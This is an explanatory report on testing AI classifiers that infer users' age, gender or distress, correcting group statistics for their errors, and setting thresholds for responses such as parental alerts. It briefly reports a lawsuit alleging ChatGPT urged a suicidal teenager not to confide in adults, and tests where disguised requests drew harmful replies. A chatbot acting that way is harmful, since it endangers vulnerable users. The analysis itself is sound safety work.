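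The Australian figures may be less certain than the number of tests suggests, because they combine results from six providers that may have tested the same pupils. If they all did, the 374 tests of 15-year-olds involved only about 62 people.

The plus-or-minus figures that Zhang and colleagues report describe variation between three runs on the same test dialogues, so they don't show how much the results might change with new dialogues. A tester who compares 40 groups should also expect about two of the 95% intervals to miss the true value by chance, so a surprising result for one group needs to be checked on a second sample.

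### Test the whole pipeline

A classifier can pass every laboratory test and still fail in use because the software around it is broken. Stewart and colleagues discovered this by accident while testing whether language models that accept audio could recognise children. They used recordings of 28 American children aged 5 to 10 and 250 pupils aged roughly 8 to 11. For each clip, they asked the models whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was, repeating each question three times.

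The models judged the children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of usable audio responses, depending on the model and the type of recording. Only three of the twelve combinations with usable data met the 5% limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash's age estimates did rise with the children's true ages, but on one set of clips its average error was 1.5 years, compared with 1.1 years for guessing seven for every child.

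Both models classified the pupils as over 13 much more often from transcripts than from audio. Given longer recordings, Gemini did so in 11.6% of responses and GPT-4o in 2.5%. Given only transcripts of the same speech, both did so in about 52%. Testing a model on audio therefore doesn't show how it will perform if a company deploys it behind a transcription program.

If a product lets users retry an age check, the error rate per user is more relevant than the rate per attempt. In a test with background noise, Gemini's error rate was 6.1% per response, but 68% of children passed as over 13 at least once in the 27 queries about each child.

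#### Two failures without an error message

In the first round of tests, Gemini estimated an average age of 36.8 for children whose true average was 7.4, and it gave confident answers about the resonant pitch of adult voices. It had received an unreadable string of characters instead of sound, because the version of Google's client library used to send requests to the model encoded each recording twice. With a newer version of the library, Gemini's estimate for one 7-year-old fell from 48 to 7.

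The researchers spent months investigating other explanations, such as sample rates and background noise, but every experiment used the same faulty library. Decoding one transmitted file to check that it contained the intended recording would have revealed the problem immediately.

The second failure began in May 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview and replaced it with gpt-audio. The new model refused all 924 requests to judge whether a child was over 13 and all 924 requests to judge whether a child was over 18. When asked for an age, it sometimes offered to help but requested the clip it had already been sent. The researchers couldn't rule out that the audio never reached it. The old model had also refused most such questions about these clips, but a company that had validated its age check on the old model would still have had no evidence about whether the check worked on the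 new one.

Neither failure produced a warning or an error code. A text-based system could also fail without warning. If a bug stopped the conversion of server times to local times, for example, messages Maria sent at 7 p.m. in São Paulo would appear to arrive at 10 p.m., and an age classifier that relied on school-day patterns would become less accurate.

As a safeguard, testers can send a small set of cases with known answers through the live system every day. Twenty recordings of young children would have exposed the encoding bug at once. Testers should also send blank or scrambled input, for which the only acceptable output is that no inference can be made.

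#### Refusals and contradictory answers

The highest error rate for audio, 42.5%, also depends on how missing answers are treated. GPT-4o gave only 259 usable answers to 750 questions about short clips, and 110 of them were wrong. The rest were refusals, technical errors or unclear replies. A product that treats everyone without a usable answer as a child would pass 14.7% of the attempts as over 13, while one that treats them as older would pass 80.1%. A company should therefore publish the number of missing answers and what its product does with them. Lueks and colleagues explain that the European Commission's reliability criterion also requires an age check to be continuously available, and a model that refuses every question doesn't meet that requirement.

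The models' answers were sometimes contradictory. In 3.2% of 8,340 pairs of answers, a model placed the speaker over 18 but not over 13. Stewart and colleagues calculated the effect of a product treating someone as over 13 only if the model both answered yes to that question and estimated an age of at least 13. This rule would have reduced the error rate for audio to below 3% in ten of twelve cases. In the worst case, 23.6% of the children would still have passed at least once in three attempts.

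The rule would probably also reject more people who really are over 13, but the study's data can't be used to estimate how many because all its speakers were younger. A model that answered no to every question would have scored perfectly. Newer models have since been released, so the error rates are less useful today than the failures in the testing process.

Testing can expose sensitive data. The researchers had to upload children's recordings to an outside platform to access one model. The platform kept the recordings by default, and nothing in its responses indicated this. The researchers discovered it by inspecting the platform and then had the files deleted.

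#### Repeat the test after every change

A validation result applies to one version of a system at one time. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt, a software library or the threshold. It should also repeat the test on a fixed schedule, because a supplier may replace a model and users' behaviour may change. During school holidays, for instance, pupils stop asking about homework and are active at different hours.

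A small routine check will often miss a moderate decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 85%, a company needs about 680 true minors in each of the two samples it compares. Running the old and new versions on the same cases usually requires fewer minors, because the tester can look at the cases where the versions disagree.

If developers keep correcting the errors they find in a test set, the system will gradually become tuned to that set. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using separate validation dialogues to choose every revision, and using the test dialogues only after the system was final. A company that tests every month needs new cases each time, ideally kept by someone outside the development team.

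### Let outsiders check

The best independent tests of age checks so far are of age estimation from faces. Australia's trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The testers tried face-based estimation on school pupils and mystery shoppers whose ages were known, and published error rates for each year of age.

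Readers need those tables because the trial's commentary doesn't always match them. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which ran the trial, writes that 11- and 12-year-olds are "reliably rejected" by a check for being 13 or over. In its table, the systems accepted 47% of the 11-year-olds and 63% of the 12-year-olds. The scheme also left two providers out of the results for age 16 because their very poor performance would have skewed the figures, though someone choosing a provider would most want to know about those two.

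The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test of face-analysis software submitted by developers. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gave the first results, for six algorithms that NIST received after a call in September 2023. NIST updated the report eight times between June 2024 and March 2025. The report breaks down errors by region, including Europe, East Africa, and East and South Asia, according to Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*.

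Repeating the tests lets outsiders follow progress. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that, in one update, the newest algorithms had lower average errors and smaller gaps between demographic groups. One of the tests is based on Challenge 25, a shop policy of asking anyone who looks under 25 to prove that they are at least 18. The lowest false positive rate on that test, the share of underage people judged to be 25 or older, was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. That margin is wide enough that small differences between the leading algorithms mean little.

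No comparable public test appears to exist for inference from chat. The Australian trial included nine providers of age inference, but the evaluators didn't try the systems or check their accuracy on real or synthetic data. They only reviewed documents and public information and interviewed the vendors. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025) calls the method "viable and effective" and reports that several participants "demonstrated high accuracy", but the accuracy claim rests on the vendors' own evidence.

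Most of the signals in that review were also unlike chat, such as the electoral roll, school enrolment and email domains. One vendor did use text input, along with navigation speed and requests for help, to flag likely under-13s. In the report's examples of inference, preteen slang supports only a low-confidence guess.

NIST's method would be difficult to copy exactly for chatbots. A face algorithm needs only a photograph, while ChatGPT's age prediction also uses the times of day when a user is active and the age of the account. An auditor can't reproduce those signals with a folder of conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts also lacked a realistic history, because they were new and belonged to invented teenagers.

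An auditor could instead recruit real users, verify their ages, and record how ChatGPT classifies their existing accounts. Users can see in their settings whether OpenAI treats them as under 18, so the auditor wouldn't need to read any conversations. The auditor would need parents' consent for minors and enough teenagers willing to admit that they gave an adult birth date. With 250 such teenagers and 1,000 adults, the auditor could estimate recall to within about six percentage points and the false positive rate to within about two, at least for people like those who agreed to take part.

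## Correcting counts and group comparisons for misclassification

A company that knows its classifier's error rates can use them to correct its published totals. Comparisons between groups are harder to correct, because errors can shrink a real difference or create one that doesn't exist. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, 2023) reviewed communication studies that used automated classifiers and found that they largely ignored misclassification.

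### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose a classifier labels users as women or men, with recall *r* for women and a false positive rate *f*, here the share of men it labels women. If the true share of women is *b*, then

observed share = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)

The company can see the observed share, and testing gives it *r* and *f*, so only *b* is unknown. Subtracting *f* from both sides leaves *b*(*r* − *f*) on the right, which gives

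true share = (observed share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that the formula fails when *r* equals *f*. The classifier is then as likely to label a man as a woman as it is to label a woman correctly, so the observed share of women doesn't depend on the true share.

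This worked example uses the ChatGPT histories collected by Zaman and Garimella. They published the two counts of mislabelled people, and the other counts below are calculated from their rounded percentages.

| | Labelled women | Labelled men | No usable label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 181 | 165 | 14 | 360 |
| Men | 56 | 623 | 18 | 697 |
| Total | 237 | 788 | 32 | 1,057 |

The model labelled 23% of the people with a label as women, but women made up 34% of the donors. The correction uses the share of all 1,057 donors whom the model labelled as women, which is 22.4%. Recall is 181/360, or 0.503, and the false positive rate is 56/697, or 0.080. The corrected share is (0.224 − 0.080) / (0.503 − 0.080), or 34%.

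The denominators have to match. Using the 23% would give about 36%, because *r* and *f* here count people without a label as not labelled women.

The correction had to give the right answer here because the error rates came from the same people. It changes only the total and leaves each donor's label unchanged.

### Error rates from another population

A company will usually measure error rates on one group and apply them to another. The new group can have a different share of women, but *r* and *f* have to be the same in both groups.

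Otherwise, the correction can make the estimate worse, as it did for the 212 Indian donors who also shared their search histories. The model labelled about 25 of them (12%) as women, when 38 (18%) were. Correcting the 12% with the error rates from all 1,057 donors gives about 9%, which is further from the truth. Recall was similar in the two groups, but the model labelled only about 3% of these Indian men as women, compared with 8% of all the men, so the correction subtracted more false positives than the model had made.

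The company couldn't tell from a result of 9% that it had made a mistake. If the model had labelled only 6% of a group as women, however, the formula would give about −5%, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues treat impossible results as a sign that the error rates are wrong or don't apply to the group, although small samples can also produce them by chance.

The correction also magnifies random error. Dividing by 0.42, as for the donors, makes any sampling error in the observed share 2.4 times as large. The donors' error rates are also uncertain, because they come from only 1,057 people. If a company used those rates to correct a figure from millions of accounts and got 34%, the margin of error would still be about five percentage points in either direction.

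When a trait is rare, the corrected estimate depends mostly on the false positive rate. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for misclassification lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error was this large mainly because the false positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

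Counts of users in distress have the same weakness. If 0.15% of users are in distress and a classifier has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags about 0.235% of users. A company that believed the false positive rate was 0.05% would correct the flagged share to 0.21%, while one that believed it was 0.2% would correct it to 0.04%.

Comparing countries or languages requires separate error rates for each. In the earlier example, a distress classifier had 90% recall in English and 45% in Portuguese. Dividing each language's count by its own recall would remove the false difference, but dividing both counts by an average recall would leave the relative difference unchanged.

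### How errors shrink a real gap

Suppose a company wants to know whether women receive more harmful answers than men, but it has only inferred genders. Let *W* be the true rate of harmful answers for women and *M* the rate for men. Of the donors whom the model labelled women, 76% were women, and of those it labelled men, 79% were men. Assume that the errors are unrelated to the outcome, so that mislabelled women receive harmful answers as often as other women, and likewise for men. Then

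rate for people labelled women = 0.76*W* + 0.24*M*

rate for people labelled men = 0.21*W* + 0.79*M*

The difference between the two is 0.55(*W* − *M*). In general,

observed gap = true gap × (precision for women + precision for men − 1)

A true gap of 2 percentage points would therefore appear as 1.1. Detecting the smaller gap would take about 3.3 times as many users.

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) uses this relationship to adjust fairness limits. A company that allows a gap of at most 2 points should lower the limit to 1.1 points if it measures the gap with these labels.

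The factor of 0.55 doesn't apply to other groups, because precision depends on the base rate. For the 212 Indian donors, precision was 0.80 for women and 0.90 for men, so a gap of 2 points would appear as 1.4 points. A company that compared the two results could wrongly conclude that women were at a greater disadvantage in one group than the other.

The correction also depends on which gap the company measures. Fabris and colleagues distinguish demographic disparity, the difference in how often a classifier flags each group, from true positive rate disparity, the difference in recall. For a distress classifier, the difference in recall shows whether it misses a larger share of women in danger than of men in danger. The same formula corrects this gap, but the company has to measure the precision of the gender labels among users who really are in danger, because the labels may be more or less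 accurate for them than for everyone else.

Misclassification also affects advertising audits. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) studied audits that target two ads at the same audience and compare who sees each one. They inferred race from names and addresses, and in a sample of North Carolina voters, 47% of the people this method labelled Black were white. In simulations, such errors caused audits to miss real bias when the sample or the bias was small. Under the researchers' assumptions, errors only hid bias, though they had expected that errors might also exaggerate it.

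One of those assumptions was that the platform's algorithm responds to people's true race, not the inferred label. The equivalent assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because a chatbot receives the same text as the gender classifier and may respond to the same clues. In the test of gender-associated wording described earlier, a small Llama model's answers changed with the wording of a request but not with the name at the end. If a chatbot gives worse answers to messages with typically feminine wording, the gap in answer quality between people labelled women and people labelled men could be larger than the gap between actual women and men.

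### How errors create a gap from nothing

Errors that are related to the outcome are called differential misclassification. They can produce a difference between two groups that are really the same. Suppose a classifier labels every woman who asks technical questions as a man:

| Group | Users | In distress | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10,000 | 300 (3%) | Man |
| Women who ask technical questions | 5,000 | 50 (1%) | Man |
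| Other women | 5,000 | 250 (5%) | Woman |

Of the 10,000 women, 300 (3%) are in distress, the same rate as for men. But the rate is 5% among people labelled women and 2.3% (350 out of 15,000) among those labelled men, so the company would report that women were in distress more than twice as often as men.

Using the formula from the previous section would make this worse. Precision is 100% for women and 67% for men, so the company would divide the observed gap of 2.7 points by 0.67 and report a gap of 4 points.

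Such errors can also reverse a real gap. If 6% of the technical women and 2% of the other women were in distress, the true rate for women would be 4%, one percentage point above the men's. But the rates calculated from the labels would be 2% for women and 4% for men.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern of errors is realistic, since Llama tended to infer from technical content that a donor was male. Nobody has tested whether the women it mislabelled are in distress more or less often than other women.

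Misclassification can distort results even when accuracy is high. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated an analysis in which 90% of the outcome labels were correct. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Correcting with a labelled subsample

The most reliable remedy is to find out the true trait for a random sample of the users being studied. Researchers can then measure the classifier's errors among those users, including whether the errors are related to the outcome.

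Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining such a sample with a classifier's output for everyone else. In its simplest form,

estimate = average prediction for users outside the sample + average of (truth − prediction) within it

Suppose a classifier labels 22% of a million users as women. The company surveys 1,000 of those users at random and finds that 35% are women, though the classifier had labelled only 23% of them as women. The corrected estimate of the share of women among all users is 22% + (35% − 23%), or 34%. This is slightly lower than the survey result because the classifier labels 23% of the sample as women, compared with 22% of all users.

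The method gives the right answer on average even if the classifier is badly biased, but a poor classifier improves precision only a little. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every prediction by a weight, which the analyst can choose so that the estimate is at least as precise as the survey alone. With error rates like those for the ChatGPT donors, the best weight is about 0.55, and a survey of 1,000 users would be as precise as one of about 1,300 without the classifier. If the classifier had 95% recall and a false positive rate of 2%, the same survey would be as precise as one of about 7,700.

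For a gap between groups, the inferred trait is the group itself. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, cover this case with a similar formula:

gap = inferred gap outside the sample + (true gap in the sample − inferred gap in the sample)

In the distress example, this is 2.7 + (0 − 2.7), or zero, apart from sampling error. The method doesn't require the errors to be unrelated to the outcome.

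Kluger and colleagues tested the combined method on a study of how house prices relate to income, roads and lights visible at night. They used true measurements for 1,500 places and estimates from daytime satellite images for 38,500 others. Over 10,000 repetitions, treating the estimates as true consistently overstated the effect of the lights. Using only the 1,500 true measurements gave results that were right on average but so imprecise that they were sometimes worse than those from treating the estimates as true. The combined method was approximately unbiased and more precise than using the small sample alone.

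For rare outcomes such as distress, the company can sample likely cases more heavily, as in a validation study, as long as it knows each user's chance of selection. When the outcome is the inferred trait, Egami and colleagues replace each prediction with a corrected value. For a user whom an expert has checked, it is

corrected value = prediction + (truth − prediction) / chance of being checked

Unchecked users keep their predicted values. Suppose clinicians check one in ten flagged users and one in 1,000 unflagged users, and find an unflagged user in distress. The classifier predicted 0 and the truth is 1, so the error of 1 is multiplied by 1,000 to match the checking rate, and the corrected value is 1,000. This value represents the roughly 1,000 similar users whom the classifier missed and nobody checked, rather than one person's outcome. The analyst then uses the corrected values in the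 comparison as if they were the true outcomes.

The method requires every user to have some chance of being checked. The company also can't use it on people who chose to verify their age or answer a survey, unless it can estimate how likely each person was to do so.

### Using probabilities instead of labels

A company without a labelled sample can split each user across groups according to the classifier's probabilities, instead of assigning everyone to a single group. If the classifier gives a user a 70% chance of being a woman, that user adds 0.7 to the count of women and 0.3 to the count of men.

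*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) compared this approach with hard labels. In its toy examples, a rich and a poor neighbourhood have 100 people each. The advantaged group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race assigns everyone to the majority group in their neighbourhood. The last column, calculated from the paper's numbers, shows the result of using probabilities instead.

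| Lending policy | True gap in approvals | Hard labels | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the rich area is approved and nobody in the poor area | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Rich area: 70% of the advantaged group and 80% of the other; poor area: 20% and 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Probabilities give the right answer in the first case because approval depends only on the neighbourhood. In the second, people in the same neighbourhood are treated differently according to race, and averaging over the neighbourhood hides the difference.

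The researchers inferred race from the neighbourhood in about 17 million US mortgage applications for which they knew the applicants' race. Hard labels overstated the gap in approvals between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while probabilities understated it. The hard-label results also depended heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

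Probabilities give the right gap only if group membership is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same clues. Chen, Kallus and colleagues point out that this always holds when an algorithm produces the outcome and the clues include all of its inputs. A chatbot's reply meets this condition if the company estimates gender from everything the chatbot received, including saved memories and account details. Probabilities may therefore work well for finding out whether women receive more harmful answers. But they would have to be accurate for each kind of conversation, and the confidence that language models state is often unreliable. The company would still need to check the probabilities against some users whose gender is known.

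The condition is much less likely to be true of distress itself, since two people can send the same messages and be in very different danger. When it fails, even well-calibrated probabilities can be badly misleading. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) used surnames and addresses to estimate the gap between the shares of Black and white voters in North Carolina who register as Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points, but the standard method using probabilities gave 24.1.

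Their alternative gave 48.5 points. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded traits. This assumption may fail when the racial categories are too broad. For example, Asian Americans named Gupta tend to have higher incomes than other Asian Americans.

Using location can also bias the result. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers using surnames alone in such cases, though this makes the estimates less precise. A chatbot company could try something similar by inferring gender from first names, but first names also reflect age and religion, which may be related to distress.

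### Bounds on the gap

If a company can't justify any of these assumptions, it can calculate every gap that is consistent with its data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an analyst with two separate datasets, one with clues and outcomes and the other with clues and group membership. They prove that even unlimited data of this kind can't determine the gap unless the clues perfectly predict either the group or the outcome.

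In the distress example, suppose the company knows from another dataset that a third of users who ask technical questions are women and that all the other users are women. It also knows that 350 of the 15,000 technical users and 250 of the 5,000 others are in distress, but not how many of the 350 are women. If none are, the distress rate is 2.5% for women and 3.5% for men. If all of them are, it is 6% for women and zero for men. The rate could be anywhere from 1 percentage point higher for men to 6 points higher for women, so the company can't tell which group has the higher rate.

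Better predictors of group membership can narrow the range. Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges when they inferred mortgage applicants' race from location and income, but narrow ones when they used genetic data to infer the race of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner.

For rare outcomes, even excellent clues to users' gender may not narrow the range of possible rates for each group. Suppose half of all users are women, 0.15% of users are in distress, and a classifier's gender label has a 99% chance of being right for each user. The 1% of labels that are wrong could include every distressed user labelled a man, or every distressed user labelled a woman. The rate for women could be anywhere from zero to 0.3%, the same range as with no classifier. Such extremes are very unlikely, but to rule them out the company would need the true genders of some of the users in distress.

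## Choosing a threshold and a response

Even with a corrected published total, what a company should do about Maria's account depends on how likely she is to be a minor and how much harm each possible mistake would cause.

### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the calibrated probability that an account belongs to a minor. If the company flags the account, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, at a cost of C(false flag). If it leaves the account alone, it makes a mistake with probability *p*, at a cost of C(miss). Assuming that correct decisions cost nothing, flagging does less harm on average when

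*p* × C(miss) > (1 − *p*) × C(false flag)

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > C(false flag) / (C(false flag) + C(miss))

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a company judges that missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If it considers the two errors equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Even a 10% threshold doesn't restrict everyone whose age is uncertain. In the earlier example of a service with a billion users, minors held about 3.6% of the accounts with adult birth dates, so such an account would stay in the adult version if there were no other evidence. To restrict it by default, the company would have to consider a miss at least 27 times worse than a false flag. Since the Youth AI Safety Institute's new test accounts started in the adult version, OpenAI's real threshold seems to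 be higher than its promise of a safer default suggests.

The ratio is a moral judgement, and a company's losses can differ from the harm to its users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, says heavy fines encourage companies to restrict too many people. Its example is the GUARD Act, a US bill on AI companions that includes fines of up to $250,000 per violation. Suppose a wrongly restricted adult cancels a subscription worth $240 a year, and one missed minor in 100 leads to the maximum fine. A miss then costs the company $2,500 on average, and it minimises its losses by restricting anyone with more than about a 9% chance of being a minor. If every miss led to that fine, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the company would restrict almost everyone it hadn't verified. With no fines, lawsuits or bad publicity, it would have no financial reason to flag anyone.

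### One million accounts

The best method on Zhang and colleagues' synthetic Chinese benchmark had a recall of 0.90 and an implied false positive rate of about 6%. If a tenth of one million accounts belonged to minors, it would correctly flag about 90,000 minors, miss 10,000 and wrongly flag 56,000 adults, so 62% of the flagged accounts would belong to minors. Error rates on a real service may differ.

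The table compares this result with two policies that need no classifier. The last column counts each restricted adult as 1 and each missed minor as 9.

| Policy | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult version for everyone | 100,000 | 0 | 900,000 |
| Classifier | 10,000 | 56,000 | 146,000 |
| Teen version for everyone | 0 | 900,000 | 900,000 |

The classifier avoids more than four-fifths of the harm of either blanket policy. Even a much worse classifier, with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 12%, would result in a total harm of 378,000, less than half that of either policy.

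Using this classifier does the least harm if missing a minor is between about 0.6 and 84 times as bad as restricting an adult. Above that range, putting everyone in the teen version would do less harm, and below it, the company should leave everyone in the adult version.

### What a wrong flag costs an adult

If ChatGPT wrongly moves an adult to the teen version, they lose access to some content until they verify their age with a selfie or document. TechRadar reports that this has happened to paying subscribers, and quotes one user who would cancel and delete their account rather than send a selfie. The OECD's *YouTube's AI Age Verification System Falsely Restricts Adult Users* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a similar problem on YouTube, where adults lost access to age-restricted videos and had to verify their age.

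Verification may take a few minutes for someone with a passport and a good camera. But Lueks and colleagues cite estimates that 11% of US adults and 60% of Americans aged 15 to 19 have no driver's licence or similar photo ID. If 11% of the 56,000 wrongly flagged adults had no such ID, about 6,200 people would depend on a selfie check or some other method. The real number would probably be higher, because a classifier is more likely to mistake a 19-year-old than a 50-year-old for a minor, and younger people are less likely to have ID.

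Verification also creates sensitive records. In an August letter to the US Senate's commerce committee, EFF (2026) cited a data breach at the chat service Discord and a hack of an age verification company. Persona promises to delete the images quickly, which would leave less time for someone to steal them but wouldn't eliminate the risk.

Losing an account can harm a user much more than losing some content. The user who wrote *Help with age verification* in May 2026 reported in November that they had got back into Claude. They couldn't position their face for Yoti's app without sight. They passed a test that involved speaking three words, but the app still couldn't estimate their age. They had to photograph a state ID, which they had still been trying to get in May, and then scan a code on a second device. They managed this partly because they have some vision. The user attends a school with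 a dormitory and never gives their age, so they may be a minor, as Anthropic suspected. But a blind adult without an ID could face the same obstacles.

Successful appeals are a poor measure of how often such errors happen. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 for all kinds of violations, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. It therefore reversed about 0.1% of bans, but this isn't the error rate, because there was only about one appeal for every 28 bans and someone who was wrongly banned may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing.

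### What a missed minor costs

A minor in the adult version may see content that the teen version would have blocked, and their parents can't receive alerts. Much worse harm is possible. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* describes a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT ignored early warning signs and urged him not to talk to adults about what he was going through.

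The harm from failing to flag a teenager is only the harm that a correct flag would have prevented, so it depends on how much safer the teen version is. Tech Times UK reports that when the Centre for Countering Digital Hate tested accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the share of harmful responses rose to 82% after researchers disguised risky requests. Moving to the teen version may therefore provide little protection for a teenager who knows how to disguise requests.

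Adding riskier content to the adult version makes mistaking a minor for an adult more harmful. *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* (Keegan) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on plans to let ChatGPT write erotica. OpenAI's council of mental health experts unanimously opposed the plan, and people inside the company warned that imperfect age estimation would probably let minors use the feature. OpenAI then delayed it. A company that adds such a feature should either lower its threshold for flagging minors or require proof of age for that feature alone. The second option would affect far fewer adults.

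### Alerts, emergency calls and silence

Mistaken alerts about distress do a different kind of harm, because they tell other people something about the user. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says the company will sometimes raise false alarms but considers it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. OpenAI therefore thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm, which under the rule implies a threshold below 50%.

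OpenAI says it shares only the information needed to keep a teenager safe. Consumer Reports tells parents that linking accounts doesn't reveal a child's conversations unless one triggers a safety notification. If the teenager was only writing a short story, the notification may lead to an awkward conversation with a parent.

A correct alert can also do harm. Suppose Maria is in distress because a parent hits her, or because she is gay and afraid that her family will find out. Alerting her parents could put her in more danger. The threshold rule doesn't account for this harm, and being more certain of her distress wouldn't prevent it. The company would need someone else to contact, such as another relative or a school counsellor.

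OpenAI may involve the police or other emergency services if it detects an imminent threat to life and can't reach a parent. Emergency services need to know where the user is, but an IP address may point to the wrong city. A needless police visit can frighten or humiliate someone, and police visits to people in mental distress have sometimes ended in injury or death.

Monitoring may lead some people to stop confiding in the chatbot. Lueks and colleagues cite an Australian study in which teenagers said that covert monitoring to enforce age rules felt invasive and undermined their trust. Suppose 1,000 teenagers in crisis would tell the chatbot about it, and a classifier finds 90% of those who do. If a fifth stay silent because they fear an alert, the classifier finds 720 instead of 900, and the chatbot never shows a helpline to the 200 who stay silent. The classifier's measured recall is still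 90%, because a validation study can only examine messages that people send.

### Who bears the errors

The total number of errors can hide large differences between groups. Among the 900,000 adults in the example, suppose 90% write in the language the developers tested most and the rest write in others. If the false positive rate is 5% in the main language and 17% in the others, the classifier still flags about 56,000 adults, but an adult writing in another language is more than three times as likely to be flagged as one writing in the main language.

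If poor calibration causes this gap, the company can fix it by calibrating the scores separately for each language. But calibration won't equalise the error rates if the groups contain different shares of minors. Suppose two users in different countries write the same messages, and adults are twice as likely as minors to write them. If minors hold 5% of accounts in the first country, the probability that the user there is a minor is under 3%. If they hold 30% in the second, it is about 18%. A 10% threshold would restrict only the second user, even if both are adults. The company could ignore country when it estimates age, but it would then miss more minors in countries where many users are young.

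The same error can also harm one person more than another. A blind adult without a passport might need months to correct a false flag that a sighted adult with one might correct in minutes. The rule uses an average harm, and the company usually doesn't know who has documents or a disability. The company can reduce the worst harm by offering several ways to prove age, including human review, and by leaving the account open during an appeal. Lueks and colleagues warn that alternatives can still create a tiered system, in which some people, such as visitors from abroad, have to give up much more privacy than others to get access.

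Writing style affects which minors are missed and which adults are restricted. Most of the models Lee tested usually answered the 17-year-old who wrote formally as they would an adult, so teenagers who write formally may get less protection. Adults who write very simply, perhaps because they have an intellectual disability or are learning the language, may be mistaken for minors. Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbot companies make this mistake.

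### Matching the response to the evidence

A company can set different thresholds for different responses, acting on weak evidence only in ways that do little harm if the evidence is wrong, and requiring better evidence for more serious steps. Before each escalation, it should compare the extra harm of escalating needlessly with the extra harm it would prevent if the danger were real.

The table applies the rule to possible suicidal planning. It uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of such planning, and invented ratios between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm. The last column shows how many times as common the evidence must be among people in danger as among everyone else.

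| Response | Harm if unneeded : harm prevented if needed | Threshold | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler answer or helpline | 1 : 99 | 1% | 7 times |
| Review by a trained person | 1 : 9 | 10% | 74 times |
| Message to a contact the user chose | 1 : 1 | 50% | 670 times |
| Emergency services | 4 : 1 | 80% | 2,700 times |

A classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1% flags people in danger 90 times as often as others. Its flag alone would justify offering a helpline or having a person review the conversation. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio would be 900, which would justify messaging a contact the user has chosen but not calling emergency services. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation may find the stronger evidence needed for the later steps.

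A death is far worse than an unnecessary police visit, but the ratio for emergency services also reflects how often a visit would prevent a death. Many people who show signs of suicidal planning never attempt suicide, and an emergency visit prevents only some of the deaths that would otherwise occur. If someone writes that an attempt is under way, the danger is more certain and a visit prevents more harm, so the company should act at a lower threshold.

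The threshold for alerting someone can also be lower when the user has consented. An adult who names a trusted contact has chosen who should know, so a mistaken message to that person does less harm than one to somebody the company picked. A teenager has to accept the link to a parent's account, but may feel unable to refuse.

Age estimates allow similar steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system with too little evidence could ask for clarification or apply a cautious policy. Some experts whom Lueks and colleagues cite would use inference only to prompt a stronger check when an adult account shows clear signs that a child is using it. Closing an adult's account does much more harm than restricting it, so it requires a higher threshold. If closing an adult's account is nine times as harmful as restricting it, and as harmful as missing a minor, the system should close an account only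 when the probability that the user is a minor exceeds 50%. The threshold for restricting it is 10%.

### Infer, verify, exclude or protect everyone

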